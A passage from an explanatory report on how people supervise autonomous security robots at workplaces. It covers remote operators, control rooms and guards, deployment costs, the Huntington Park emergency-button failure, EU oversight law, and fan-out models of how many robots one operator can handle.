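# Human oversight of autonomous security robots in workplaces

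## Security robots at work and the people who supervise them

A security robot is a mobile machine that patrols a site by itself and reports what its sensors detect. Companies use wheeled, legged and flying robots to patrol warehouses, stadiums, offices and industrial yards, often at night and at weekends. Typically, someone in a remote centre watches the video and checks each alert (a message from the robot or its software that something may need a person's attention), staff at a desk on site choose the response, and a guard goes out to the gate or door. The site's protection therefore depends heavily on these people, who have to notice what the robot reports and, which is harder, what it fails to report.

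### The machines

Indoor robots roll on wheels, and their makers try to make them look suited to an office. *Call in the Robots*, a product page from the guard company Allied Universal, describes one called Cobalt, which is five feet one inch tall, has a fabric shell, and carries thermal and visible-light cameras, microphones, a badge reader and a touch screen. Another wheeled robot began a public trial at a Kuala Lumpur bus terminal in June 2026. The company that runs security there expects the robot's software to flag unattended bags, smokers, blocked paths, overcrowding and people lying on the ground, according to The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL’s bus terminal*.

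Outdoor wheeled robots are heavier. The K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, weighs about 400 pounds and has all-round video, thermal imaging, number-plate recognition and an intercom, according to ASIS International's *Force Multiplier* (2018). The Argus, made by SMP Robotics, has a thermal camera that can pick out a person at 200 metres and a car at 800. Six fixed cameras cover the directions its main camera is not facing. The Argus specifications come from *Evaluation of Mobile Robot Teams for Security of Caltrans Equipment Yards* (Delshad Sisi and Linke, 2025), which engineers at the University of California, Davis, wrote for Caltrans, the state's transport department.

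The same engineers ran their field test with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The security company Asylon fits Spot with a zoom camera, a thermal camera and a data link and rents it out as the DroneDog. Two DroneDogs patrolled an equipment yard in San Bernardino for six months in 2024, taking turns to recharge in weatherproof kennels. Half an hour of patrol used about 31 percent of the battery, and the average patrol covered a little over a kilometre. Legs matter on stairs and rough ground, but Delshad Sisi and Linke thought wheels might work as well on a flat yard like this one. They also found that remote monitoring was limited, because the 720p, low-bitrate video was too coarse to show a distant intruder well and the robot's own movement made so much noise that Asylon recorded no sound.

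Security robots also include drones. Asylon's Guardian is kept in a box on the site, flies programmed routes or takes off when a sensor raises an alarm, and streams visible and thermal video. A site can use more than one type of robot. ASIS International reports that the logistics company GXO uses two robot dogs and a drone system to check the doors, gates and entry points around a warehouse.

### What "autonomous" covers

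In practice, "autonomous" means that the robot follows a route and detects things along it, though people still do some of the navigating. Damon Henry, Asylon's chief executive, estimates that the company's robots can handle about 90 percent of a typical patrol, with operators stepping in at crosswalks, doorways and other awkward spots, according to The Next Web's *Security guards quit at nearly twice the rate of other workers* (2026). The share was far lower in the Caltrans pilot two years earlier, where remote operators drove the robot on every patrol. Asylon now advertises more than 350,000 completed "autonomous missions", but the Caltrans experience is a reason not to read that number as a measure of how little driving people did.

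Detection software sorts what the cameras pick up into classes such as "person" or "vehicle" and raises an alert when one appears where or when it should not. People still make most of the decisions about how to respond, and at Asylon a person verifies every threat. Some robots, however, play a recorded warning on their own to anyone they detect in a closed area. Asylon also announced in 2026 that it would send patrol video to another firm's software, which can notify the people concerned and open an incident file under the customer's written procedures. That software takes over part of the routine that follows a detection, but guards still do any physical work the site requires.

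### Four human roles

The remote operator works in an off-site centre, watches several robots (six to eight at Asylon), checks their alerts, and can take over driving or speak through a robot. The robot company usually employs the operator, who may never have visited the site. The job can involve many tasks. In the Caltrans pilot, the same operator steered the robot, looked for intruders and filtered out false alarms, with support from a wider operations team.

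The site control room is the employer's own security desk, which receives confirmed events and decides how to respond. Some sites have no remote centre between the robot and the control room. At the Kuala Lumpur terminal, for example, the robot's alerts go directly to a controller in the control room, who assesses the scene, talks to bystanders through the robot's speaker and sends the nearest guard.

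On-site guards handle tasks that require someone to be physically present. At the GXO warehouse, they or the operations staff deal with hazards that the robots report, such as an open hatch in the yard. Henry says guards at Mercedes-Benz Stadium in Atlanta used to walk the surrounding streets on the third shift and can now stay indoors until somebody has to respond in person. Enrique Lopezlira, an economist at the UC Berkeley Labor Center who co-wrote its report on guards, told The Next Web that he expects this to shift human work towards the hardest and highest-stakes tasks.

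Other employees and visitors simply encounter the robot. They may be passers-by who want help (a Knightscope machine in Sequim, Washington, has an emergency button that reaches dispatchers, according to the Sequim Gazette) or early-shift staff who find a robot dog in the driveway. They can end up supporting the system without having been hired to do so. Twice during the Caltrans pilot, a weekend power cut left one robot stranded outside its kennel and the other shut inside. Patrols stopped for 80 hours the first time and 56 the second, until yard staff returned and recovered the machines. The three employees who answered the researchers' survey generally felt that they had too little training for this kind of work. That is a very small sample, but the outages make their complaint easy to believe.

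### Why employers buy them

Employers struggle to keep security guard posts filled. Turnover in the US security guard industry reached 89 percent in 2024, down from a peak near 99 percent in 2022 but still above the 66 percent across the private sector, according to UC Berkeley Labor Center figures reported by The Next Web. This does not mean that 89 of every 100 guards quit, because turnover rates normally count departures against jobs, and one post can change hands several times in a year. The rate may also cover more than guards, since the UC Berkeley Labor Center's Baltimore factsheet measures turnover for the whole investigation and security sector, in which guards hold about three-quarters of the jobs. Center for American Progress' *Low Standards Hurt Security Officers’ Ability To Make Ends Meet* puts annual turnover only at "more than 50 percent". The exact level is uncertain, but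 more than 40 percent of guarding companies named turnover as their top challenge in a survey covered by ASIS International's *Guarding Companies Face the Challenge of High Turnover*.

Pay explains much of it. The median officer earns $18.70 an hour, about 73 cents for every dollar the typical US worker earns, according to a summary of the Berkeley report by the campaign Stand for Security (2026). Guards also die on the job at more than twice the rate of workers overall, and assaults and other violence cause nearly two-thirds of the fatal injuries. Using a robot for an outdoor patrol at night keeps one person out of that danger.

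The usual cost comparison comes from the vendor. Asylon charges between $120,000 and $170,000 a year for a service that includes robots, maintenance, software and remote operators. Henry compares this with roughly $250,000 for a guard post staffed around the clock. His figure for the guards is plausible, since it works out at about $28.50 an hour over the 8,760 hours in a year, enough to cover the median wage and some overheads. But the employer saves money only if it then leaves the post without a guard. Some of Asylon's clients do this with posts that would otherwise be vacant, but a client that keeps its guards pays for both.

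Delshad Sisi and Linke give figures that do not come from a sales pitch, and these show a smaller gap between the cost of robots and guards. Two robots for 112 hours a week cost about $142,000 for six months, or $284,000 a year. One human guard at the same yard cost $110,000 a year. If that pays for a forty-hour week, which the researchers do not specify, matching the robots' hours would take 2.8 guards and cost about $308,000. So at 2024 prices the two options cost nearly the same. Asylon has since made its service cheaper, and longer contracts have lower rates.

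It is less clear whether the robots prevent crime. The yard had four confirmed cases of theft or vandalism in the five months before the pilot and none during it, but the researchers acknowledge that six months at one yard is a short trial. Henry reports that theft and vandalism at the Atlanta stadium fell to zero, though that figure comes from the vendor.

Deployment in 2026 is small compared with the guard industry, which employs more than a million people in the United States. Asylon had about 25 customers and 50 robots in August. In October it signed a five-year, $17 million contract with Securitas, one of the world's largest guarding companies. Henry told Koetsier (2026), in *Biggest robot security deal ever?*, that the deal was among the field's largest, if not the largest. Koetsier's *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (2026) reports that the contract covers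 26 robotic systems at a US critical infrastructure organisation. That comes to about $131,000 per system per year, which is within Asylon's normal price range. Other vendors are selling one or two robots at a time. SecurityInfoWatch's *RAD Builds ROAMEO Presence With Third Order From Logistics Client* (2026) reports that a global logistics client ordered its third patrol vehicle from the manufacturer RAD.

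Many customers have also given up on the robots. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that Proof News, a non-profit newsroom, found at least 21 deployments since 2015 and established that at least 13 had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and the most cancellations. San Antonio's airport, for example, tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024, found that it struggled with badges, communication and navigation, and turned down a $21,000 annual lease. Proof's count is incomplete (Asylon alone claims more robots than Proof found deployments), and a search of news stories probably picks up public bodies and embarrassing failures more readily than warehouse contracts that get little attention. Still, Knightscope bought a security guard company in 2026 and now sells human guards and robots together.

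### From MDARS to supervisory control

The idea of one person overseeing several patrol robots is much older than today's market for them. In 1989 the US Army and Navy began the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System (MDARS) to make a shrinking guard force more effective at military warehouses. *Controlling Multiple Security Robots in a Warehouse Environment* (Everett, Gilbreath and colleagues, 1994) describes a console designed to handle up to 32 robots. The robots followed stored routes and screened their own sensor readings for nuisance alarms. When a robot detected an intruder, got lost, failed a self-test or ran low on battery, software at the console ranked the event against any others. The software assigned a control station to the most urgent event, and the guard could take over the robot and its camera from there.

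The MDARS system was designed for up to 32 robots, but the 1994 tests used only two real robots and four simulated ones. In the 1998 trial at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama, one robot did most of the patrolling and a second served as backup and weekend cover, while demonstrations for visitors added two simulated robots. *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot* (Laird, Everett and colleagues, 1999) also acknowledges that the guards had about two hours of training and needed considerably more. The US Department of Energy later deployed the first of three MDARS robots at its Nevada nuclear site, according to DOE's *HSS Helps Pioneer "Robot" Patrol Technology*.

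Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person sets goals, watches and steps in. MDARS used a version called monitoring by exception, in which the guard looks only when the system raises an alert. The Caltrans pilot barely counted as supervisory control, because the operators were driving. This difference matters when comparing sites, because only a driver has to keep watching the picture.

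The concepts for analysing such work come from research on aviation, process plants and other automated systems rather than security robots. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that a task has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. ASIS International describes a patrol at a US shopping centre after closing time, when a robot's thermal camera registered a hot spot at a kiosk (gathering) and the robot sent an alert (analysis). The command centre chose to send somebody (decision), and a security officer walked over and found a curling iron still plugged in (action). It is common today for the robot to handle the first two stages and people the last two.

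### Errors, trust and use

A security robot can be right or wrong whether it raises an alert or stays silent. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, has a name for each of these four outcomes.

| | The system raises an alert | The system stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A real event is under way | Hit | Miss |
| Nothing is happening | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real events that produce an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful occasions that produce one. For a given sensor and algorithm, the two rates rise and fall together. If an engineer lowers the threshold so that a half-hidden figure at the fence triggers an alert, more shadows and foxes will trigger one too. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but also misses some intruders. Better sensors can improve both rates at once, and a fault can worsen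 them. At Anniston, a robot that had worked reliably for months began to report intruders with high certainty in an empty warehouse. The engineers traced the fault to conductive dust from worn brushes in its rotating sensor head.

The same four outcomes apply to the operator who checks the robot's alerts. An operator who dismisses a genuine alert turns the robot's hit into a miss for the site, while one who recognises that a fox triggered the alert stops a false alarm from reaching the guard. Detection rates for the robot alone are therefore a poor guide to how the robot and its operator perform together.

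How an operator treats alerts depends partly on trust, which Lee and See distinguished from use in 2004. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Use is behaviour that an observer could record. The two often go together, but an operator who has little trust in the robot may still accept its assessment at the end of a busy shift because there is no time to check, and one who trusts it may check every alert because the procedure requires it. Questionnaires measure the attitude. Of the three Caltrans respondents, one wanted more robot patrols, one did not and one was neutral. Those answers recorded opinions of the system, and the patrol logs were needed to find out how people worked with it.

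## How a patrol is shared between robot, remote operator and guard

A robot dog and a drone patrol Citizens Bank's campus in Johnston, Rhode Island. Asylon supplies the machines and the remote operators who watch them, while the bank's own security staff decide how to respond. Security Management's *Prioritizing Patrols* describes the arrangement through interviews with Derek Lemire, who manages the bank's physical security systems, and Brent McLaughlin, Asylon's chief operations officer. Both have reasons to speak well of it, but their account is detailed enough to show how information about an event passes from the robot to the guard and where it could get lost.

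### A mulch fire at Citizens Bank

The bank's offices and car parks take up half of the 120-acre campus. The other half has sports fields and walking paths open to the public, so a stranger on the grounds may just be a parent on the way to a soccer match. The DroneDog follows a programmed route and looks for open doors, people who seem to be loitering or hiding, and vehicles that are overheating or idling. When it returns to recharge, a pilot in Asylon's remote centre launches the Guardian drone, which can fly for about 30 minutes in winds of up to 25 miles an hour. Together, the two machines patrol for roughly 16 hours a day.

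The bank had previously tried one company for ground robot patrols and another for drones. Its security team struggled to combine the two services, especially because somebody had to manage the pilot's licences. Asylon's service includes licensed pilots, which helps explain why the bank does not employ the people who operate its robots.

Fire is one of the more common problems the dog finds. The landscaping uses mulch, which can ignite from a dropped cigarette or by heating up on its own when damp. If the dog detects something unusual, it alerts an analyst at Asylon, who can look at the video. The analyst cannot smell smoke, as a guard on foot could, and sees nothing outside the camera's frame. There may also be no alert if the mulch is still too cool to cross the software's threshold. If the analyst decides that the warm patch is harmless, the bank may never hear about it.

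If the analyst thinks the alert is real, they phone the bank's control room. The call conveys the place, the type of event and how urgent it seems, but not the picture, and some of the analyst's doubt can get lost. A faint warm patch that might be a fire easily becomes "a fire" when somebody repeats it. But the control room officers have local knowledge that the analyst lacks. They may know that a contractor is working late or that the caterers have propped a door open, and can then drop the matter.

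The control room then chooses the response. It may send a security officer to check a door, or call the police or the fire department for something serious. The officer receives only a location and a short description, but can see, hear and smell the scene on arrival, though the site has lost time by then. Asylon's staff control the robot dog itself, so a bank officer who wants it out of the way presumably has to ask them.

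The effects of these checks multiply. Suppose the software flags 95 percent of real events, the analyst passes on 95 percent of those, and the control room acts on 95 percent of the calls. The site then responds to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, of real events. The checks also reduce responses to false alarms. If the analyst passes on one false alarm in ten, and the control room acts on one in ten of those, a guard goes out for only one in a hundred.

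Lemire says that his team has put out several mulch fires after alerts from the dog, and that the fire department had to come to one larger incident. This is decent evidence that the arrangement can work from detection to response, although nobody can count the fires that the dog missed. He also says that the campus has gone almost seven years without a major incident, a car break-in or a stolen catalytic converter, but this is weaker evidence. The bank only began looking to replace its earlier robots in 2022, so Asylon cannot have been there for the whole period, and a suburban corporate campus might have had little crime anyway.

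### Cobalt's specialists

Cobalt's office robots have remote operators, whom the company calls specialists. Cobalt Robotics' *Robot Specialists* (2018) lists four roles for them: security guard, pilot, concierge and analyst.

As a guard, the specialist assesses whatever the robot cannot deal with alone, such as an unexplained sound or a leak, and informs the right people. As a pilot, the specialist sends the robot somewhere new or drives it directly. If the robot detects a fire alarm, for example, the specialist can confirm the alarm, drive the robot around the floor, ask people to leave and check that they have gone. As a concierge, the specialist talks to people over two-way video, which includes greeting employees, asking for badges and making sure that guests check in. This role probably matters more in an office than in an equipment yard, because most people a robot meets in an office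 after hours have a good reason to be there.

As analysts, specialists help Cobalt's engineers choose new features, update maps and revise each customer's post orders, which are the written instructions for guards at a site. They also answer questions from the software, such as whether a photo contains a person. Cobalt uses the answers to train detection models for each customer, site and location within a site. This should reduce the number of questions over time. But a specialist's wrong answer also becomes part of the training data, so its effects can last beyond the shift.

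Cobalt Robotics' *How can I trust Cobalt's Security Specialists to elevate the human judgment* describes daily operation as divided between two jobs. A pilot checks that the robots are keeping to their schedules, guides them past obstacles and changes their routes when necessary, such as when a hallway closes for maintenance. An event analyst reviews the events that the software has tagged and compares them with the site's criteria. In the Caltrans pilot, by contrast, one operator both steered the robot and looked for intruders. Splitting the jobs lets the analyst study an image without also having to steer, but the pilot and the analyst have to tell each other what they have seen.

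Besides phoning, as at Citizens Bank, Cobalt's event analyst can pass on an event in the customer's daily report, through an app or by email, depending on how serious it is. A dripping tap, for example, does not justify a phone call at night. The analyst's choice of channel affects how soon the customer responds, because an event in the daily report may get no attention until somebody reads the report. Customers can check some of these decisions by watching live feeds on a dashboard, requesting recordings or sending the robot to a particular place. An officer in the control room who has the dashboard does not have to rely on the analyst's description.

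Cobalt trains its specialists for a week with online lessons, group instruction and practical exercises, and then on the job. The MDARS guards at Anniston had only about two hours of training. Cobalt argues that its service is better than on-site guards because robots never get tired or bored and their recordings are more reliable than a guard's memory. The claim about recordings is fair, but the specialist who checks the robot's alerts can get as tired as any guard.

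### What the robot's 90 percent covers

Damon Henry's estimate of 90 percent, which The Next Web reported in August 2026, refers to navigation and leaves operators with little driving. At a Hawaii site belonging to the seed and chemicals company Bayer, Boston Dynamics counted more than 2,500 Asylon patrols covering over 1,500 miles. That is about a kilometre per patrol, similar to the average at the Caltrans yard, so operators would drive about 100 metres of each patrol. If Henry meant time rather than distance, they would drive for three minutes of a half-hour patrol.

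The remote operator drives the robot in short bursts, and each time has to work out where it is and what is around it before moving it. The places where the robot needs help can also matter for security. A doorway, for example, is hard for a legged robot to get through and is a likely way in for an intruder. An operator busy steering through it has less attention to spare for a damaged lock.

The share of a patrol that robots complete without help probably varies a lot between sites. SiliconANGLE (2025) says DroneDogs patrol either autonomously or under remote control, and Asylon's *Robotic Security Operations Center* advertises remote piloting while also calling the DroneDog "fully autonomous". A robot needs less help in an open yard with a level path than on a campus with roads and doors. A buyer would learn more from the number of interventions per patrol at a similar site than from a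 general percentage.

The estimate also does not cover how well the robots recognise threats. Henry's company has a person verify every threat, but a person can only verify threats that the software flags or an operator happens to notice. If the software overlooks a man behind a parked truck and no operator notices him, nobody will check whether he is a threat. The four stages of automation from the first section help to distinguish between navigation, detection and response.

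| Stage | Robot and its software | Remote operator | Site control room and guards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Travels most of the route and records video and heat | Drives at difficult spots and moves in for a closer look | Guards inspect the scene in person |
| Analysing it | Flags people, vehicles, open doors and hot spots | Confirms or dismisses each alert | The control room adds local knowledge |
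| Deciding what to do | Selects a recorded warning, on some systems | Decides whom to notify and how urgently | The control room chooses between a guard, the emergency services and no response |
| Acting | Plays the warning | Speaks through the robot or notifies the site | Guards close doors, put out fires and deal with people |

Remote operators take part in all four stages, so their job is broader than the usual description of "checking alerts". They also share decisions with the control room, which chooses how to respond to an event only after an operator decides to report it. Under a contract that gives the employer "the final decision", the employer therefore decides only on the events that operators report.

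People still do most of the work of responding to incidents. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company near Columbus, Ohio, told 404 Media that a robot cannot calm down a tense situation. She has a commercial interest in that view, but the nearby city of Dublin was also disappointed, and ended a two-year trial of a Knightscope robot in a downtown park after less than ten months. A spokeswoman said the robot had not fully met the city's needs. It had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests, though the lack of arrests might also be because the park was quiet.

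### Continuous watching and monitoring by exception

In continuous watching, the operator looks at the video throughout the patrol and may notice events that the software misses. In monitoring by exception, the operator waits for an alert, as operators at the MDARS console and Cobalt's event analysts do. Cobalt says that one specialist can cover several sites and robots because most sites have very little activity that needs a person.

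McLaughlin gives an example of continuous watching. An Asylon drone was following a client's fence next to a railway when its pilot saw two heat signatures moving back and forth beside a train. A closer look suggested that two people were robbing it. Asylon called the client's security team and the local police, and the thieves left in a white sedan. Detection software might also have flagged the two people, but people near a railway line are not unusual, and these two looked suspicious because they were moving back and forth.

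Under monitoring by exception, the operator can reject the software's false alarms but can do nothing about the events it misses. An operator who watches the video continuously can catch some of those too. If the software flags 90 percent of real events and the operator notices half of the rest, together they catch 95 percent (these numbers are only illustrative). But most patrols are uneventful, so the employer pays somebody to look at fences and empty car parks all night, and people are not good at that for long.

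In practice, the same operator often watches one robot's video continuously and checks the others only when they raise alerts. While the operator drives a robot across a road, alerts from the other robots, of which an Asylon operator may have five to seven, may have to wait until it has crossed. Asking a vendor whether a person monitors the robots around the clock is therefore not enough, because a centre can be staffed at all hours while nobody watches a particular robot's video unless it raises an alert.

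Cobalt keeps recordings of its patrols for up to 30 days. A recording shows what the camera captured, but not whether anyone was watching at the time. To check that, an employer needs a log of which feeds the operator had open, when each alert arrived and when somebody dealt with it.

### The emergency button in Huntington Park

In 2019 the police department of Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, was testing a Knightscope K5 in a public park. The robot was marked "POLICE" and had an emergency button. When a fight broke out in the parking lot, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed the button. It played a message telling her to step out of the way, then continued along its route, sometimes reminding people to keep the park clean, according to Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*. About fifteen minutes later, paramedics took away a woman with a cut on her head.

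The story comes from an NBC News report, *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019). AI Incident Database's *Incident 77* lists it with four other articles, but those that cite NBC are not independent sources. MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* draws on a public-records request. It confirms that the department introduced a Knightscope robot that summer, but not what happened during the fight. The date is slightly uncertain, since the database gives 4 October 2019 and the NBC report says only that the fight had happened "recently".

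According to Business Insider, police chief Cosme Lozano told NBC that the robot was still on trial and that its button called Knightscope, not 911. ScienceAlert's *Police Robot Ignores Woman Who Tried to Call the Police*, also citing NBC, adds that calls would go to Knightscope only until the department had made its own arrangements. Lozano headed the department using the robot, so he was in a position to know, and his statement did not flatter his department. The route of the call is therefore fairly well established, although the evidence is one official's statement to one news outlet.

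It is much less clear what happened at Knightscope's end. IFLScience's *Californian RoboCop Had To Deal With Its First Crime* quotes Guebara as saying that the robot "just kept ringing and ringing". That suggests that the button placed a call and nobody answered, but the call may have failed to connect, or somebody may have picked up too late. The accounts also disagree about who reached the police. Business Insider says that Guebara dialled 911 herself, while IFLScience names another witness, Rudy Espericuta. Neither account shows that a working button would have spared the injured woman, who may already have had the cut when Guebara reached the robot.

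The failure was in how people had set up the robot's button, although headlines said that the robot "ignored" a woman's call for help. She had already recognised the fight, so the robot needed only to connect her to somebody who could send an officer. The button was instead connected to Knightscope, a company that could not send one directly. Even if a Knightscope employee had answered, that employee would still have had to call the police and explain what was going on.

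The police also lacked the live video they were supposed to have. When the department introduced the robot, it said the cameras streamed to officers' phones, according to Bitdefender, but Gizmodo reports that police could not see the video at the time of the fight. The robot looked like part of the police, but its button and cameras were both connected to the manufacturer. Knightscope's later robot in Sequim has a button that reaches dispatchers, so such a connection is possible. Testing the button on the robot's first day in Huntington Park would have shown that calls did not reach the police.

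### What EU law requires of the supervisor

The European Union has gone further than most in specifying what the supervisor of an autonomous machine must be able to do, though its law does not cover Citizens Bank's campus or Huntington Park. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for manufacturers. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from Pilz, which makes industrial safety equipment. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not change that date.

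A wheeled or legged security robot falls under these rules if its maker sells it in the EU and it has an autonomous mode, meaning it can carry out all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Drones mostly do not, because the regulation excludes means of transport by air, and aviation law covers their safety. The regulation also excludes machines specially designed for police purposes, but an ordinary security robot with police markings would probably not qualify.

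The regulation requires such machines to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. It defines this as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. EU law therefore accepts monitoring by exception. The information must show the supervisor, completely and accurately, how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether its position is safe. It must also warn of current or imminent situations that are dangerous or unforeseen and require intervention.

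The supervisory function may allow the supervisor only to start the machine, stop it, and move it to a safe position and state. These actions must be possible only while the supervisor can see the area, directly or through a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must continue to perform its own safety functions when it carries out a remote order. It must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

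That last rule is sensible for a heavy machine in a factory, but read literally, it also requires a security robot to stop when it loses its connection to the supervisor. An intruder with a radio jammer could then end the patrol. Employers would therefore need to treat a lost connection as a reason to send somebody, not only as a technical fault.

Remote operators also do more than the supervisory function allows. The regulation treats a person who guides a machine by remote control as a "driver", and other rules then apply. The control unit must clearly identify which machine it controls. The machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if a regular confirmation signal does not arrive in time. An Asylon operator who takes over at crosswalks would switch between supervisor and driver several times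 in one patrol.

Orders in between, such as sending a robot to look at a particular door or changing its route, are harder to classify because they are neither ordinary driving nor one of the supervisor's three permitted actions. Official guidance may settle this, but it was still unfinished in April 2026, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the EU's machinery expert group. The compliance firm IBF Solutions reports that one of the drafting groups is working on autonomous mobile machines.

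These requirements all concern the danger from the robot itself. A robot could meet them without detecting any burglars, provided it did not run people over and its supervisor could stop it.

### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its strictest duties to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking it oneself.

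Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. When a vendor supplies both the robot and the operator, the vendor and the employer may each be a deployer, so they should set out in their contract who has these duties.

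Most security robots would not trigger either article merely by detecting a person in a closed yard. It depends on how the robot is used, and two of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act could easily arise on a patrol. One is remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The other is using AI to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. Reading a badge at the door is not biometric identification, but the same robot could come under the act if the employer added face recognition.

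For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. An arrangement like the one at Citizens Bank has two people who could do this, the remote analyst and the control-room officer. But the officer would need to see the images too, because simply accepting the analyst's conclusion over the phone would hardly count as separate verification.

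Robots could also have become high-risk because the act covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products that an outside body must assess. Software that stops a robot before it hits somebody is a safety component, but software that looks for intruders probably is not, because it protects the site rather than protecting people from the robot. Until 2026, Articles 14 and 26 applied by this route to products under the Machinery Regulation.

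The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. In principle, a manufacturer therefore does not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

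The replacement will not be complete. The Commission has to carry over the part of the act that contains Article 14, so the design requirements for human oversight should return in some form, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. So a manufacturer may have to make a robot's AI safety component easy to oversee, while the deployer has no matching duty under Article 26 to give the overseer enough training and authority. National workplace-safety law may fill part of the gap.

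For the uses in Annex III, including face recognition and the evaluation of workers, Articles 14 and 26 still apply directly. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the European Union extends the exemption to later units of the same model. A vendor could therefore keep selling an unchanged face-recognition robot after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, although public authorities that use such systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

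A milder duty already applies to robots outside the high-risk class. Article 4, as amended by the Omnibus, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate the systems for them, including remote operators and control-room officers. Companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so a short course might be enough to comply.

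## How many robots one operator can supervise

The Next Web reports that each remote operator at Asylon supervises six to eight robots spread over several sites. The MDARS console was designed for up to 32 robots, far more than its trials used. The EU rules on oversight set no maximum.

Even "six to eight" is hard to interpret, because the count may include robots that are not moving. If customers' robots take turns recharging, as the two in the Caltrans pilot did, an operator with eight robots may have only four on patrol at a time, which is much easier than watching eight.

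### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. They estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT), which they call "interaction effort", is how long a person needs to restore acceptable performance. This includes working out what is wrong, which often takes longer than pressing the buttons.

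Suppose a robot patrols for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes the operator can help nine other robots for a minute each before returning to it, so one person can run ten robots. In general:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

The result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich use the example of a simple robot that drives towards a target and stops at trees and rocks, so it is obvious when it needs help. A security robot can miss an open gate and keep driving at full speed. If the employer relies on software to flag the gate, neglect time lasts until the next alert or difficult crossing. If the operator is also supposed to catch what the software misses, the robot needs constant watching, so its neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is close to one. An employer therefore has to choose between continuous watching and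 monitoring by exception before it can decide how many robots to assign to each operator.

A longer neglect time is also not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot lengthens its neglect time, since the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A slow patrol robot would need less help per hour but would check fewer doors.

Interaction time is hard to observe because a person can think about a robot without touching the controls. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure fan-out and the time robots stay active, then use the equation to calculate interaction effort. A remote centre could do something similar. Counting only the minutes operators spend driving would underestimate how much attention its robots need.

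### Why waiting lowers the ceiling

The basic formula works only if the robots take turns. In practice, one may need help while the operator is busy with another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

When robots never have to wait, this gives the same answer as before. For the robot that needs one minute of help after every nine, an average wait of 30 seconds lowers the fan-out from ten to seven, and a wait of one minute lowers it to 5.5. A robot is out of action while it waits as well as while it gets help, so waiting makes each stoppage longer.

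Robots wait either because they are in a queue or because the operator has lost situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has lost track of a robot does not know that it needs help, so it waits until somebody notices.

Cummings and Mitchell measured both in an experiment with 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Waiting in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waiting for the operator to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds. They counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, so being busy does not explain the larger figure.

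Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Monitoring by exception reduced the problem but did not remove it. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between waits caused by queueing and waits caused by not noticing is large.

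### Six to eight robots at 10 percent each

The calculation here assumes that an Asylon robot takes 10 percent of an operator's time, as no published figure gives the actual share. Damon Henry's estimate of 90 percent is for the patrol, not the operator's time. The actual share could be higher because operators also check alerts and phone customers, or lower because robots in their kennels probably need little attention.

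If each robot needs a person 10 percent of the time, the basic formula gives a fan-out of ten, above Asylon's six to eight. But several robots can need help at once. If their needs arise independently, the chance that none of six robots needs help at a given moment is 0.9^6, or 53 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is 35 percent. Two or more need the operator at the same time 11 percent of the time, rising to 19 percent with eight robots.

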